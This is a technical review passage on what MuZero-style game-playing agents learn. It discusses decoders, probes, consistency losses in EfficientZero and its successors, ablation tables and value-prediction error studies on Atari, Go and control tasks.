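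Each decoder reverses the layers of the representation network. If *d* is the decoder, the full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d\sum_{k=0}^{5} l^d\big(o_{t+k},\,d(s_t^k)\big)+\lambda_c L_c,$$

where $L_c$ is a consistency loss and the two λs are weights. The sum covers the encoded state and all five unrolled states. Unlike MuZero's own loss, the decoder term uses the boards that follow position *t* as targets, and its error passes back through *g* and *h*.

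| Setting | Board games | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Go 9×9×18, Gomoku 15×15×4 | 96×96×32 (eight screens with actions) |
| Decoder output | The whole observation | The current screen in colour, 96×96×3 |
| Residual blocks (groups of layers) | 3 | 2 |
| Simulations per move | 16 | 18 |
| Stored experience | 40,000 games | 1 million frames |
| Decoder weight $\lambda_d$ | 1 | 25 |
| Consistency weight $\lambda_c$ | 0 | 1 |

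All the agents trained for 60,000 steps with batches of 512, on a machine with four graphics cards. Guei and colleagues also trained a baseline for each game with $\lambda_d$ set to 0 and everything else unchanged. The Atari baselines therefore kept the consistency loss, which plain MuZero lacks.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
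| Breakout (mean score) | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (mean score) | 4,528.70 | 3,732.80 |
| Pong (mean score) | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The Elo figures come from 200 games against the baseline, with 400 simulations per move. A lead of 89 points corresponds to scoring about 62.5% and a lead of 49 points to about 57%. The Atari scores are averages over each agent's last 100 games of self-play. Guei and colleagues concluded that the decoder has no significant overall effect on playing strength, which is fair given how much strength varied between similar training runs. Agents trained with and without the decoder could still have different latent states, even if they play equally well.

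### Decoded boards and screens

For positions from the end of training, the boards decoded from the encoded states had the stones in the right places. The decoded Atari screens had roughly the right outlines, but the Breakout ball was missing and the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurred. Guei and colleagues then gave the final networks positions that strong agents seldom reach, taken from the earliest self-play games. The decoded boards now included blurred stones that were not on the real boards, and bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball were blurred or missing from the decoded Atari screens.

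They then decoded unrolled states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 applications of *g*, and compared each picture with the real observation and the picture decoded from the encoded state at the same time step. At 0 steps, the unrolled and encoded states are identical. In Go and Gomoku, the unrolled pictures stayed accurate for a small number of steps but were blurred by 20. In the Atari games, errors accumulated faster, especially in small moving objects. The displayed scores tended to blur after any unrolling, and the ball in Pong, the paddle and bricks in Breakout, and Pac-Man and the ghosts could blur too.

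The pictures from encoded states are an essential control. Even without unrolling, some Gomoku boards had wrong, blurred stones, which Guei and colleagues attributed to the larger board. In Breakout, the ball was also missing from these pictures, so its absence after 10 or 20 steps is not evidence about the dynamics network.

Guei and colleagues also applied PCA to the decoded observations, whereas the Leiden study applied it to the latent states. In both board games, the path of decoded boards followed that of the real boards for the whole game, even when *g* had run from the first move without a new observation. In the Atari games, the two paths stayed aligned when each state came from five steps of unrolling, the length used in training, but not when the unroll had begun at the start of the episode.

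### Error curves over a thousand games

To put numbers on this, Guei and colleagues averaged errors at each time step over 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. They unrolled the model either from five steps earlier or from the start of the game, so at move 40 the longer unroll had applied *g* 40 times. They measured five quantities:

- the squared error between the decoded and real observation;
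- the cosine similarity between the unrolled and encoded state, which compares the directions of the two arrays and ignores their lengths;
- the cross-entropy between the policies predicted from the unrolled and encoded states;
- the squared error between the values predicted from those two states;
- the squared error between the predicted and real reward.

Only the observation and reward errors are measured against the real game. A low value error means that *f* gives nearly the same value for the unrolled state as for the encoded one, and both values could be wrong.

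Errors generally grew with unrolling, though less in board games than in Atari. They were larger for the early games. In Go and Gomoku the latent, policy and value errors rose and fell from move to move and were higher for the second player's moves. In Pong the reward and value errors spiked at regular intervals, because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong times.

Two of the trends have more than one explanation. In Breakout the policy error sometimes fell as the game went on, and Guei and colleagues inferred that the model predicts the opening less accurately than later phases. But cross-entropy also falls when policies favour one move more strongly. Two identical policies have a cross-entropy of 0.69 if they split 50–50 between two moves, and 0.33 if they split 90–10. Some errors in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man also levelled off after about 100 steps, which the researchers took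 as a sign that the model may keep errors from growing indefinitely. But errors would also level off once an unrolled state carried no information about the current screen, because further steps couldn't make the decoded picture much worse on average. The poor alignment of the long Atari unrolls makes this explanation plausible.

### Why the board games decode better

Guei and colleagues linked the contrast between board games and Atari to visual complexity. A decoder has to produce 1,458 numbers for a Go position, nearly all of them 0 or 1, and 27,648 for an Atari screen. Go positions are even easier to decode than their size implies, because each observation includes the stones from the last eight turns. After one move, 14 of the 16 stone planes show boards that were already in the previous observation, and the decoder can get them right if the latent state retains them. An error averaged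 over all the planes will therefore look small for the first few steps even if the newest board is wrong.

The games also differ in what determines the next observation. In Go, the current board and the move determine the next board. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts also move, and the model has to predict their movements from the agent's actions alone. The agents' networks and training data differed too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of visual complexity from the effects of these other differences. The Atari agents' decoded pictures were worse even though those agents had 25 times the decoder weight and a consistency loss that the board-game agents lacked.

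### Decoders trained with the agent and decoders fitted afterwards

The largest doubt about these results concerns the decoder's own influence. Let θ be the weights of the agent's three networks and φ the weights of the decoder. Joint training, which Guei and colleagues used, solves

$$\min_{\theta,\varphi}\; L_{\text{MuZero}}(\theta)+\lambda_d L_d(\theta,\varphi).$$

A decoder fitted afterwards solves

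$$\min_{\varphi}\; L_d(\theta^*,\varphi),$$

where θ* stays frozen at the values the agent reached by itself. In the joint problem, the optimiser can lower the decoder's error by changing the latent states. In the frozen problem, it can only make better use of what they already contain.

In the two-room world, the smallest perfect model keeps one number for the room and none for the lamp. A decoder that has to output 1 for red and 0 for blue can do no better than 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. With a weight of 25, that error adds 6.25 to the loss at each of the six latent states in a training unroll, or 37.5 in all. Joint training can remove this loss by having *h* store the lamp's color in a second number and *g* flip it at every step. The rewards, policies and values don't change, but the decoder now predicts the color perfectly, even 20 steps ahead. A decoder fitted afterwards to the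 original one-number model would stay at chance, so a researcher who saw only the jointly trained decoder's results could wrongly conclude that MuZero tracks the lamp.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* trained a decoder on the states of a frozen agent. The decoder recovered the screen from encoded states whether or not the agent had trained with a consistency loss, but recovered it from unrolled states only if the agent had. Guei and colleagues noted that their own unrolled pictures were much better, and suggested their higher decoder weight as a possible reason. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier decoder had no influence on the agent. The failure without the consistency loss is also ambiguous, because the decoder appears to have learned from encoded states. If unrolled states lie in another region, as they did in the Leiden plots, the decoder could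 fail on them even when they contain the screen.

Other experiments confirm that training a readout jointly with the model changes the model. DeepMind compared the two arrangements on its agents in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), and only the jointly trained model kept track of a character's position over several steps. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained a different kind of world model together with a linear readout of game variables. This made the variables easier to decode from the hidden state and reduced the drift in the model's predictions when it ran without new observations.

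### Changing the decoder's weight

Guei and colleagues retrained the Go and Breakout agents with different decoder weights, with and without the consistency loss.

| Game | Decoder weight | Strength without consistency loss | Strength with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 0.1 | 1,131 | 965 |
| Go (Elo) | 0.5 | 919 | 1,035 |
| Go (Elo) | 1 | 1,089 | 977 |
| Go (Elo) | 2 | 947 | 1,040 |
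| Breakout (score) | 1 | 350.90 | 384.12 |
| Breakout (score) | 15 | 351.47 | 382.47 |
| Breakout (score) | 25 | 330.61 | 358.90 |
| Breakout (score) | 35 | 367.12 | 359.39 |

Strength follows no clear trend. The Go ratings vary by more than 200 points, so the main Go agent's 89-point advantage is well within that variation.

The weight did affect the pictures. In Breakout, they were mostly wrong at weights up to 15 and much better at 25 and above, though the agents played no better at the higher weights. In Go, the pictures were clear at every weight. The only errors were misplaced stones at weights below 1, in a *ko*, a situation where the players could capture and recapture single stones forever if the rules didn't prevent it.

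For Breakout, a heavier weight on the decoder's loss could have improved the pictures by changing the latent states, or just by making the decoder's own updates larger. Guei and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, so multiplying the loss by 25 makes those updates 25 times larger before clipping, which they applied to the decoder's gradients to avoid sudden spikes in its loss. Training a new decoder on each frozen agent's latent states would separate the two explanations. The project page offers the models trained with decoders, but the agents trained without one would be more useful for this test.

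The Go results are more reassuring for plain MuZero. With a weight of 0.1, the decoder term puts little pressure on the networks to store information that the other loss terms don't require, yet the decoder still recovered the board almost intact. That fits the theory, since the policy term requires different latent states for positions where the search favors different moves. That plain MuZero also stores the board remains an inference until someone decodes the latent states of a Go agent trained without a decoder.

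### The missing ball

No ball is visible in the Breakout agent's decoded screens, yet the agent averaged 359 points. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for its human reference. An agent that scores this high almost certainly has the ball's position in its latent states in some form, so the decoder probably failed to reconstruct it.

This can happen because a small object barely affects the image loss. A four-pixel ball covers less than 0.05% of a 96×96 screen, so leaving it out adds only about 0.0004 to the mean squared error, on a scale where inverting a black-and-white screen gives an error of 1. Minimizing squared error also produces blur when the ball's position is uncertain. If the ball is equally likely to be in either of two places, the error is lowest when the decoder draws it at half brightness in both. With ten equally likely places,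 each gets a tenth of the brightness and the ball is barely visible. A latent state that locates the ball to within a few pixels could therefore help the agent plan and still decode to an image with no visible ball.

### Probes and interventions in 2025 and 2026

A probe avoids the pixel problem by using a small model, often linear, to predict one quantity, such as the ball's horizontal position, from frozen latent states. Researchers usually score it by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS, an agent whose model predicts Atari screens. In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an *R*² of 0.85 and its vertical position with 0.58, while a probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31 for the horizontal position. IRIS learns to predict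 the screen, so the result doesn't carry over to MuZero, but the same probe would show whether Guei and colleagues' latent states encode the ball's position.

Only one study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted linear probes to MuZero-style latent states. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained two agents to play Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. One was a plain MuZero baseline, and the other had extra outputs for predicting the winner and the players' ranks. Haile fitted the probes to latent states from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. For the baseline, the probes predicted the number of face-down cards with an *R*² of 0.75 and the sum of the visible cards with an *R*² of 0.48. For the hidden cards' values, *R*² was below zero in the baseline, while in the modified agent it was 0.08 for a player's own cards and 0.17 for the opponent's.

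Haile concluded that the baseline discards hidden information entirely, but a failed linear probe can't establish that. The scores are also oddly low. The average Skyjo card is worth about 5, so the total of the face-down cards could be guessed fairly well from their number, which can be decoded quite well from the same latent states. Scores below zero may reflect how the probes were fitted as much as what the agent knows. The visible-card results are firmer, and they show that a MuZero agent trained without a decoder encodes at least some of what it observes in a form that probes can read. The latent states came from decisions in actual games, so the study doesn't test the dynamics network.

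To test whether an agent uses the information a probe finds, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they edit the latent state and observe what the model does next. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published one on a MuZero-style agent. The closest is Haile's test, which switched off the modified agent's information about which player it was. The intact agent won 81% of games against the altered one, but the test changed an input to the prediction network and didn't isolate any feature of the game.

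*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that is missing. Its model predicts the motion of two colliding discs from a hidden state of 192 numbers. Liu and Chen edited that state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, to represent a different velocity for one disc, then let the model run on its own for 12 steps. The model's predictions followed the intended new trajectory. Edits to position failed the controls, so success with one variable doesn't guarantee success with another. The equivalent in a Go agent would be to add a stone to the latent state, unroll several moves, and check whether the policy treats that point as occupied.

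Probes on encoded states can also miss the failures that matter most for search. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four versions of a planning agent had probe scores within 0.03 of each other in *R*², but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, isolated one cause, errors in the dynamics. They used the true state of a CartPole task as the latent state and added noise to the transitions. Probes still decoded the state perfectly, but the agent's reward fell.

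Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also compared encoded with unrolled states in three kinds of trained agent, none of them MuZero. TD-MPC2, which like MuZero learns from reward and doesn't reconstruct its observations, could solve its tasks even when its unrolls were very inaccurate. When it learned CartPole from images, its agreement score after ten steps was 29.6%, where 100% is a perfect match. The score counts any displacement of the unrolled states as error, even if it is harmless.

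## Experiments that change the training loss: EfficientZero and consistency

Some experiments change the training loss instead of examining a trained agent with plots, decoders or probes. If two agents differ in only one term of the loss, a reliable difference between them shows what MuZero's loss leaves out. The two main additions researchers have tested are a reconstruction loss, which trains a decoder jointly with the agent, and a consistency loss, which pulls unrolled states towards the states encoded from the observations at the same time steps.

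### How a consistency loss works

A training step with a consistency loss has four parts.

1. The program encodes the observation at time *t* and applies *g* five times, using the moves actually played. Plain MuZero does the same.
2. It also encodes each of the next five real observations with *h*, which plain MuZero does not do.
3. It measures the distance between the unrolled and encoded states for each moment and adds the total, suitably weighted, to the loss.
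4. When it computes the gradient, it treats the encoded states from part 2 as constants.

With squared distances, the added term is

$$L_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}(s_{t+k}^0)-s_t^k\big\rVert^2,$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", marks the part that training treats as constant.

In the two-room world, the model that marks every unrolled state with *q* = 1 has zero MuZero loss, but its consistency loss is 1 for each unrolled state, or 5 for the whole unroll. Training can remove this loss by making *g* output *q* = 0, without changing any reward, policy or value. The one-number model that ignores the lamp already has zero consistency loss, because its *h* doesn't encode the lamp's colour and *g* therefore doesn't have to match it. A consistency loss makes *g* predict whatever *h* encodes but, unlike a reconstruction loss, doesn't require *h* to encode more.

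The stop gradient guards against collapse, in which *h* and *g* output the same array for every situation and match each other perfectly. Suppose *h* multiplies some feature *x* by a factor α, and let $\hat x$ be the best prediction of the next value $x'$, meaning the average of the possible outcomes. The loss is $\alpha^2\,\mathbb E[(x'-\hat x)^2]$. If both sides can move, its slope in α is

$$2\alpha\,\mathbb E[(x'-\hat x)^2],$$

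which is positive whenever the prediction is imperfect. Training then shrinks α, and the loss falls although no prediction has improved. If the target $\alpha x'$ is a constant, the slope is

$$-2\alpha\,\mathbb E[\hat x\,(x'-\hat x)]=0,$$

because the errors of an average prediction cancel out. With α = 1 and equally likely outcomes of 0 and 2, the prediction is 1 and the two slopes are 2 and 0. (MuZero's rescaling of latent states rules out uniform shrinking, but not a single fixed array for every situation.)

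The stop gradient removes the pressure to collapse, but a collapsed model would still have zero consistency loss. MuZero's other loss terms also discourage collapse, since identical latent states can't produce different values. *MSPR* (2026), which trains agents to reach specified goals, adds another safeguard by taking its targets from a copy of the encoder that changes only at intervals.

The consistency loss still trains *h* despite the stop gradient, because each unroll starts from an encoded state and the error passes back through *g* into *h*. Adding the loss can therefore change an agent's encoded states as well as its unrolled ones.

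### Tests on small control problems

De Vries and colleagues tried both kinds of loss after they found that encoded and unrolled states took separate paths. They called their consistency loss "contrastive", although it doesn't push any states apart.

The CartPole experiments varied the weight of the added loss, the length of the unroll and the size of the latent state. A version of AlphaZero with the real rules solved the game consistently, while plain MuZero solved it about 75% of the time. Neither addition improved on plain MuZero's rate, and success dipped at the middle weight of 0.1. In MountainCar, over ten repetitions, both additions sped up learning, especially the consistency loss, but all the agents eventually reached the same performance.

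De Vries and colleagues suggested that the rewards explain the difference. CartPole gives a reward at every step, so MuZero's own loss soon provides plenty of training signal. In MountainCar, the rewards provide little information until the car reaches the goal, but the consistency loss gives *g* a target at every step.

In new plots of MountainCar, both additions brought the encoded and unrolled paths closer together, and the consistency loss made them nearly coincide. The paths stayed separate in the plain agents, which still learned to play equally well. The gap may therefore have slowed learning in this game, but it didn't limit the final result.

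De Vries and colleagues also tested the agents "blindfolded", giving them a real observation only every *x* steps so that they had to rely on their models in between. All the agents could handle 10-step gaps, but performance declined when the gaps were longer. Only one agent, which had a consistency loss and a latent state of four numbers, still solved MountainCar with 200 steps between observations, although it had been trained with its model unrolled for just three steps.

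This result comes from a single repetition, and the agent with the same loss and a latent state of eight numbers did not match it. MountainCar is also deterministic, and a regular swing gets the car up the hill, so an agent could succeed by tracking the rhythm of the swing even if its latent state no longer gave the car's exact position.

Scholz, Weber and colleagues (2021) at the University of Hamburg independently proposed the same two additions in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision*. They argued that separate regions for encoded and unrolled states waste capacity and can also cause problems during search. Plain MuZero can use a different code after each application of *g*, and training covers only the codes that arise within the unroll. A search often goes deeper than the unroll, where *f* and *g* may receive codes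 they were never trained on. The marker in the two-room example is harmless because it stays at 1, but one that grew with every step would eventually leave the range covered by training.

They modified muzero-general and averaged the results of 32 runs in CartPole and 25 in LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft and loses 100 points for crashing. The table shows mean scores and standard deviations near the end of training.

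| Agent | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MuZero | 281 ± 162 | −35 ± 93 |
| Consistency loss | 296 ± 175 | 32 ± 146 |
| Reconstruction loss | 376 ± 149 | 43 ± 133 |
| Both | 411 ± 131 | 100 ± 124 |
| Both, with pretraining | 336 ± 162 | 105 ± 117 |

The consistency loss alone made no clear difference in CartPole, where a gap of 15 points over 32 runs could easily be due to chance. In LunarLander, it gained 67 points, about twice the standard error. The reconstruction loss helped more in both games.

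The pretrained agents spent their first 5,000 training steps on the two added losses alone, without learning from rewards. In LunarLander they then reached a mean score of zero in about half as many steps as the agents without pretraining. This suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from learning how the environment works while rewards are scarce. Scholz and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether the latent states became more consistent, or whether predictions stayed more accurate beyond the length of the training unroll.

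### EfficientZero's three changes

EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero with reanalysis, brought the consistency loss to Atari. Its paper, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, identifies three problems that arise when an agent learns from only about two hours of play.

**Too little training signal for the model.** A reward or a value is a single number, while the encoding of the next screen has thousands. EfficientZero therefore adds a consistency loss based on SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels. The program slightly shifts the screens and alters their brightness, then unrolls five steps and encodes the real screens that followed. A small network, the projector $P_1$, turns each latent state into 1,024 numbers. On the unrolled side only, a second network, the predictor $P_2$, processes the result. The loss for each pair is the negative cosine similarity,

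$$-\cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(P_1(s_{t+k}^0)),\;P_2(P_1(s_t^k))\big).$$

This loss can be low even when the latent states differ, because $P_1$ can discard a marker such as *q* and $P_2$ can correct for one. A low loss shows only that the unrolled state contains enough information to predict the projection of the encoded state, which is a weaker condition than the two states being close.

In Pong, a player who doesn't move will clearly miss the ball, but the exact step at which the player loses the point is hard to predict. EfficientZero predicts the running total of rewards along the unroll, called the value prefix. If the model predicts the point at step 3 but it comes at step 4, single-step predictions are wrong at both steps, while the running total is wrong only at step 3. On a fixed set of Pong data, a network that predicted each reward separately had lower training error, but one that predicted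 the value prefix had much lower error on new data after five steps.

The value prefix also changes what a latent state has to contain. An LSTM, a network with its own memory, computes the running total from the whole series of latent states. Two identical unrolled states can therefore lead to different reward predictions if the LSTM's memory differs. In plain MuZero, the latent state would have to contain the information that the LSTM keeps in its memory.

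The value target can be out of date because it adds up several rewards from a stored game, which an older and usually weaker version of the agent played. EfficientZero uses fewer of these rewards when the game is older, then runs a new search from the position where it stops adding rewards. In the game Up'n Down, this reduced the average error of the targets from 0.66 to 0.57, measured against values estimated with the final agent.

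### Removing one change at a time

In an ablation study, Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn to measure its contribution, and retrained the agent on 26 Atari games. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference. The last row shows their own implementation of MuZero.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without correction of old targets | 1.475 | 0.836 |
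| Without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Removing the consistency loss lowered scores the most by far. Half of the fall in the mean comes from three games (Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing), but the median also fell, so the effect was broader. The score dropped in 21 games, stayed the same in Freeway and rose in Alien, BattleZone, Chopper Command and Private Eye, mostly by small amounts. In a further test on eight games, agents trained on unaltered screens did about as well overall, so the altered screens were not the main cause of the consistency loss's benefit.

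The effect sizes in individual games are less certain. Without the consistency loss, the agent scored 237 on Breakout in the main ablation but only 12 in the further test, which used slightly shorter training. The full agent's score changed much less, from 414 to 389.

Ye and colleagues ran their decoder test on frozen agents to find out why the consistency loss mattered. Unrolled states, up to five steps ahead, decoded into a recognisable screen only for the agent trained with the loss. They concluded that without it, *g* and *h* produce states with different distributions.

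That conclusion agrees with the Leiden plots, and here the two agents shared the same code and differed in one loss term. But the pictures don't show that the unrolled states were useless for planning. The agent trained without the consistency loss scored nearly eight times the human reference in Breakout. Either its unrolled states contained information that the decoder didn't recover, or the agent played well with little help from the search.

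### Testing the losses separately

The EfficientZero ablation measures the effect of a consistency loss on an agent that already has the other two changes. In *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Popovici (2025) added each loss separately to MuZero with reanalysis. The agents had 100,000 steps of experience in each game. The consistency loss followed EfficientZero's design but used unaltered screens, and both losses had a weight of 2. The table gives mean scores with 95% confidence intervals, from ten runs in Pong and five in each other game.

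| Game | MuZero | With consistency loss | With reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 7.4 (2.9 to 12.1) | 12.1 (6.5 to 16.8) | 8.4 (3.3 to 13.3) |
| Breakout | 66 (43 to 101) | 88 (71 to 105) | 45 (35 to 54) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 923 (786 to 1,043) | 649 (547 to 766) | 644 (549 to 741) |

Both losses made the agent worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which is the clearest difference from plain MuZero. The gain from consistency in Pong could be due to chance. In Breakout, one plain run scored 135 while the other four scored between 35 and 55. That run raises the plain mean, so a typical consistency run did better relative to a typical plain run than the means suggest.

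Popovici attributed the pattern to the complexity of the games, since Ms. Pac-Man has a maze and several ghosts to predict. A related explanation is the theoretical conflict between consistency and correct values when the next state is uncertain, such as when the model can't predict where a ghost will go.

Changing the weight of the consistency loss in Pong gave an erratic series of scores:

| Weight | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
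|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 7.1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 0.2 |

Popovici inferred that the loss interacts with the rest of the algorithm in complex ways. Chance is a simpler explanation for most of the variation across weights, because runs with the same weight differed by 27 points or more. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* also found no clear trend in playing strength when it varied its loss weights.

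The two plain MuZero baselines also scored differently in Pong. Popovici's averaged 7.4, while the one in the EfficientZero paper averaged −6.7 with the same amount of experience and mostly the same network architecture. The implementations differed in their optimiser and normalisation, among other details. This 14-point gap is about three times the gain that Popovici measured from the consistency loss, so comparing an EfficientZero agent with a MuZero agent from another codebase gives only weak evidence about the effect of the loss itself.

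### UniZero and later successors

*UniZero* (2024), whose code is part of LightZero, accepts that encoded and unrolled states can diverge, but argues that a consistency loss can create a new problem. An unrolled state depends on an earlier observation and all the actions since, while its target encodes only the latest observation. Matching the two can therefore remove information about the past that the latest observation doesn't show. *UniZero* calls this mixing of the current state with its history "entanglement".

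They tested the idea in Pong. MuZero with a consistency loss learned quickly when each observation contained four frames, but failed to learn the game within 500,000 steps when each contained only one. This result fits the argument, but it could also have another cause. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so any agent that starts its search from one encoded frame would be at a disadvantage, whatever its loss. The argument also applies less to DeepMind's MuZero, which encodes a series of recent positions or screens.

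UniZero keeps the history outside the latent state. A transformer receives the recent latent states and actions and predicts the next latent state. The loss compares this prediction with the encoding that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the real next observation, and no gradient flows through that encoding. Adding a reconstruction loss had a negligible effect in Pong and in a memory game.

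Unless it states otherwise, *UniZero* uses "MuZero" to mean MuZero with a consistency loss, so its main comparisons are not with a MuZero trained on DeepMind's objective.

Other successors have moved further from that objective. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) divides the latent state into objects and trains the dynamics to match the output of a frozen, pretrained encoder. A frozen target can't collapse, but it comes from pretraining rather than from the agent's own rewards, so these latent states are poor evidence of what MuZero's loss would produce. As of late 2026, no paper on a MuZero successor appears to report distances between encoded and unrolled states with and without a consistency loss.

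### What such agents show about plain MuZero

A consistency loss directly trains an agent's unrolled states to match its encoded ones, so an agent trained with it is weak evidence about how well those states match in an agent trained without it. The two experiments that compared latent states with and without the loss, one on MountainCar and one on Atari, both found a difference. EfficientZero's decodable unrolled states therefore can't support a claim that DeepMind's MuZero has them too. The same caution applies to the Atari pictures in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, whose agents were also trained with a consistency loss.

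These agents are better evidence of what is possible. EfficientZero shows that a small dynamics network can preserve the basic contents of an Atari screen for five steps. If a plain MuZero agent of the same size doesn't, its training is a more likely cause than a lack of capacity.

The effect of the consistency term also depends on whether the game is deterministic. In a deterministic game such as Go, a large enough model can predict every reward, policy and value correctly and have zero consistency loss. The added term then selects among models that the plain loss already allows, so plain training could have produced the resulting agent, though not necessarily as a typical result. When the next state is uncertain, the two losses can favour different models unless the value function is linear in the latent state. Voelcker and colleagues point out that such a latent state can be difficult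 to learn.

Failures in agents with an added latent loss may apply to plain agents more readily than successes do. Voelcker and colleagues list TD-MPC2 among the agents with such a loss, yet its unrolled states still drifted badly in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's CartPole test. If states drift that far despite direct training against drift, there is no obvious reason to expect a plain agent with similar networks and data to match its encoded states better. The plain agent could still predict rewards and values well, since its loss trains those predictions and doesn't constrain the rest of the state. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies this kind of implicit learning in linear systems, where researchers can prove results about it.

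The most useful comparisons are between two versions trained in the same codebase, as DeepMind's own agents were in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*.

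## Comparing the model's value predictions with the real environment

A gap between encoded and unrolled states affects planning only if it changes the rewards, policies or values that the search uses. Researchers can check the predicted rewards directly against the real game. Jinke He and colleagues at the universities of Delft and Leiden did this in *What model does MuZero learn?*, first posted in 2023 and published at the ECAI conference in 2024. They used trained models to predict the rewards for sequences of actions, took the same actions in the real environment, and compared the totals. They then ran the same tree search with the learned model and with the real rules to see how much the model's errors worsened planning.

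### The agents

He et al. chose three deterministic environments in which the agent can observe everything it needs: CartPole, Breakout, and LunarLander with its randomness removed. Chance and hidden information therefore can't explain the errors they found.

| Setting | CartPole | LunarLander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Codebase | muzero-general | muzero-general | EfficientZero |
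| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Steps unrolled in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Time to train one agent | 3 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |

The latent states in the two control problems were small, with eight numbers in CartPole and ten in LunarLander. Training ran for ten times muzero-general's default number of steps in CartPole and five times in LunarLander. By the end, the agents played almost optimally, so the errors aren't just due to stopping training too early. An earlier version of the paper reported only ten Breakout agents. The later version reports 20, although its table of settings still lists ten random seeds.

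He and colleagues trained their Breakout agents without EfficientZero's consistency loss. The main text describes the setup as the same as EfficientZero's, but according to the appendix, they used EfficientZero's code without its improvements to MuZero. Their results therefore bear directly on MuZero's own objective.

### Measuring the error

In this study, "learned model" means the dynamics network *g* and the rewards it predicts. The representation network supplies the starting latent state, but the value network is not involved. The model's value for a sequence of actions is the discounted sum of the rewards it predicts for those actions.

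For a sequence **a** of *H* actions starting at time *t*, let $u_{t+k}$ be the real reward after the *k*-th action and $r_t^k$ the predicted one. The two totals are

$$v(\mathbf a)=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k},\qquad \hat v(\mathbf a)=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{k-1}r_t^k,$$

and the value prediction error for the sequence is $|v(\mathbf a)-\hat v(\mathbf a)|$. A policy π makes some sequences likelier than others, so its error is

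$$E_\pi=\Big|\sum_{\mathbf a}\Pr(\mathbf a\mid\pi)\,\big(v(\mathbf a)-\hat v(\mathbf a)\big)\Big|.$$

The policy picks its actions in the real environment. The model only has to predict what those actions will earn.

In a made-up CartPole example with four steps and no discounting, the agent earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up.

| Actions | Real rewards | Real total | Predicted rewards | Predicted total | Error |
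|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left four times | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Left and right in turn | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

The model's prediction is 0.6 too high for one sequence and 0.6 too low for the other, so the errors cancel and $E_\pi$ is exactly 0 for a policy that follows each sequence half the time. But a planner that compared the two predicted totals would push left four times and drop the pole. A low error for a policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is good for planning. Scoring sequences one at a time, as only one of the three evaluation tests does, comes closer to measuring the accuracy required for search.

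### Predicting the agent's own behaviour

The easiest test for a model is evaluating the policy that produced its training data. He and colleagues sampled states from the agents' own play and estimated the model's error in predicting the behaviour policy's value, over horizons from one step up to the length of the training unroll. In all three environments, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. An appendix extends the horizon to 50 steps. The exact figures for these experiments appear in He's later doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Learned Abstract Models For Efficient Planning and Learning* (2025). The figures for the fully trained agents are as follows.

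| Environment | Error over the training unroll | Error over 50 steps | Increase in horizon | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.25 (10 steps) | 3.77 | 5 times | 15 times |
| LunarLander | 8.26 (10 steps) | 32.36 | 5 times | 3.9 times |
| Breakout | 0.29 (5 steps) | 2.83 | 10 times | 9.8 times |

Jinke He and colleagues concluded that these models cannot be fully value equivalent, since they mispredict the value of even the policy that collected their data. They attributed the larger errors at 50 steps to compounding, in which a mistake in one latent state carries over into every later one.

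Of the three environments, only CartPole's errors clearly compound in these figures. If every predicted reward were wrong by the same small amount in the same direction, the total error would grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, even if the latent states didn't deteriorate. Breakout's errors grew at about that rate, and LunarLander's grew more slowly, perhaps because some cancelled out.

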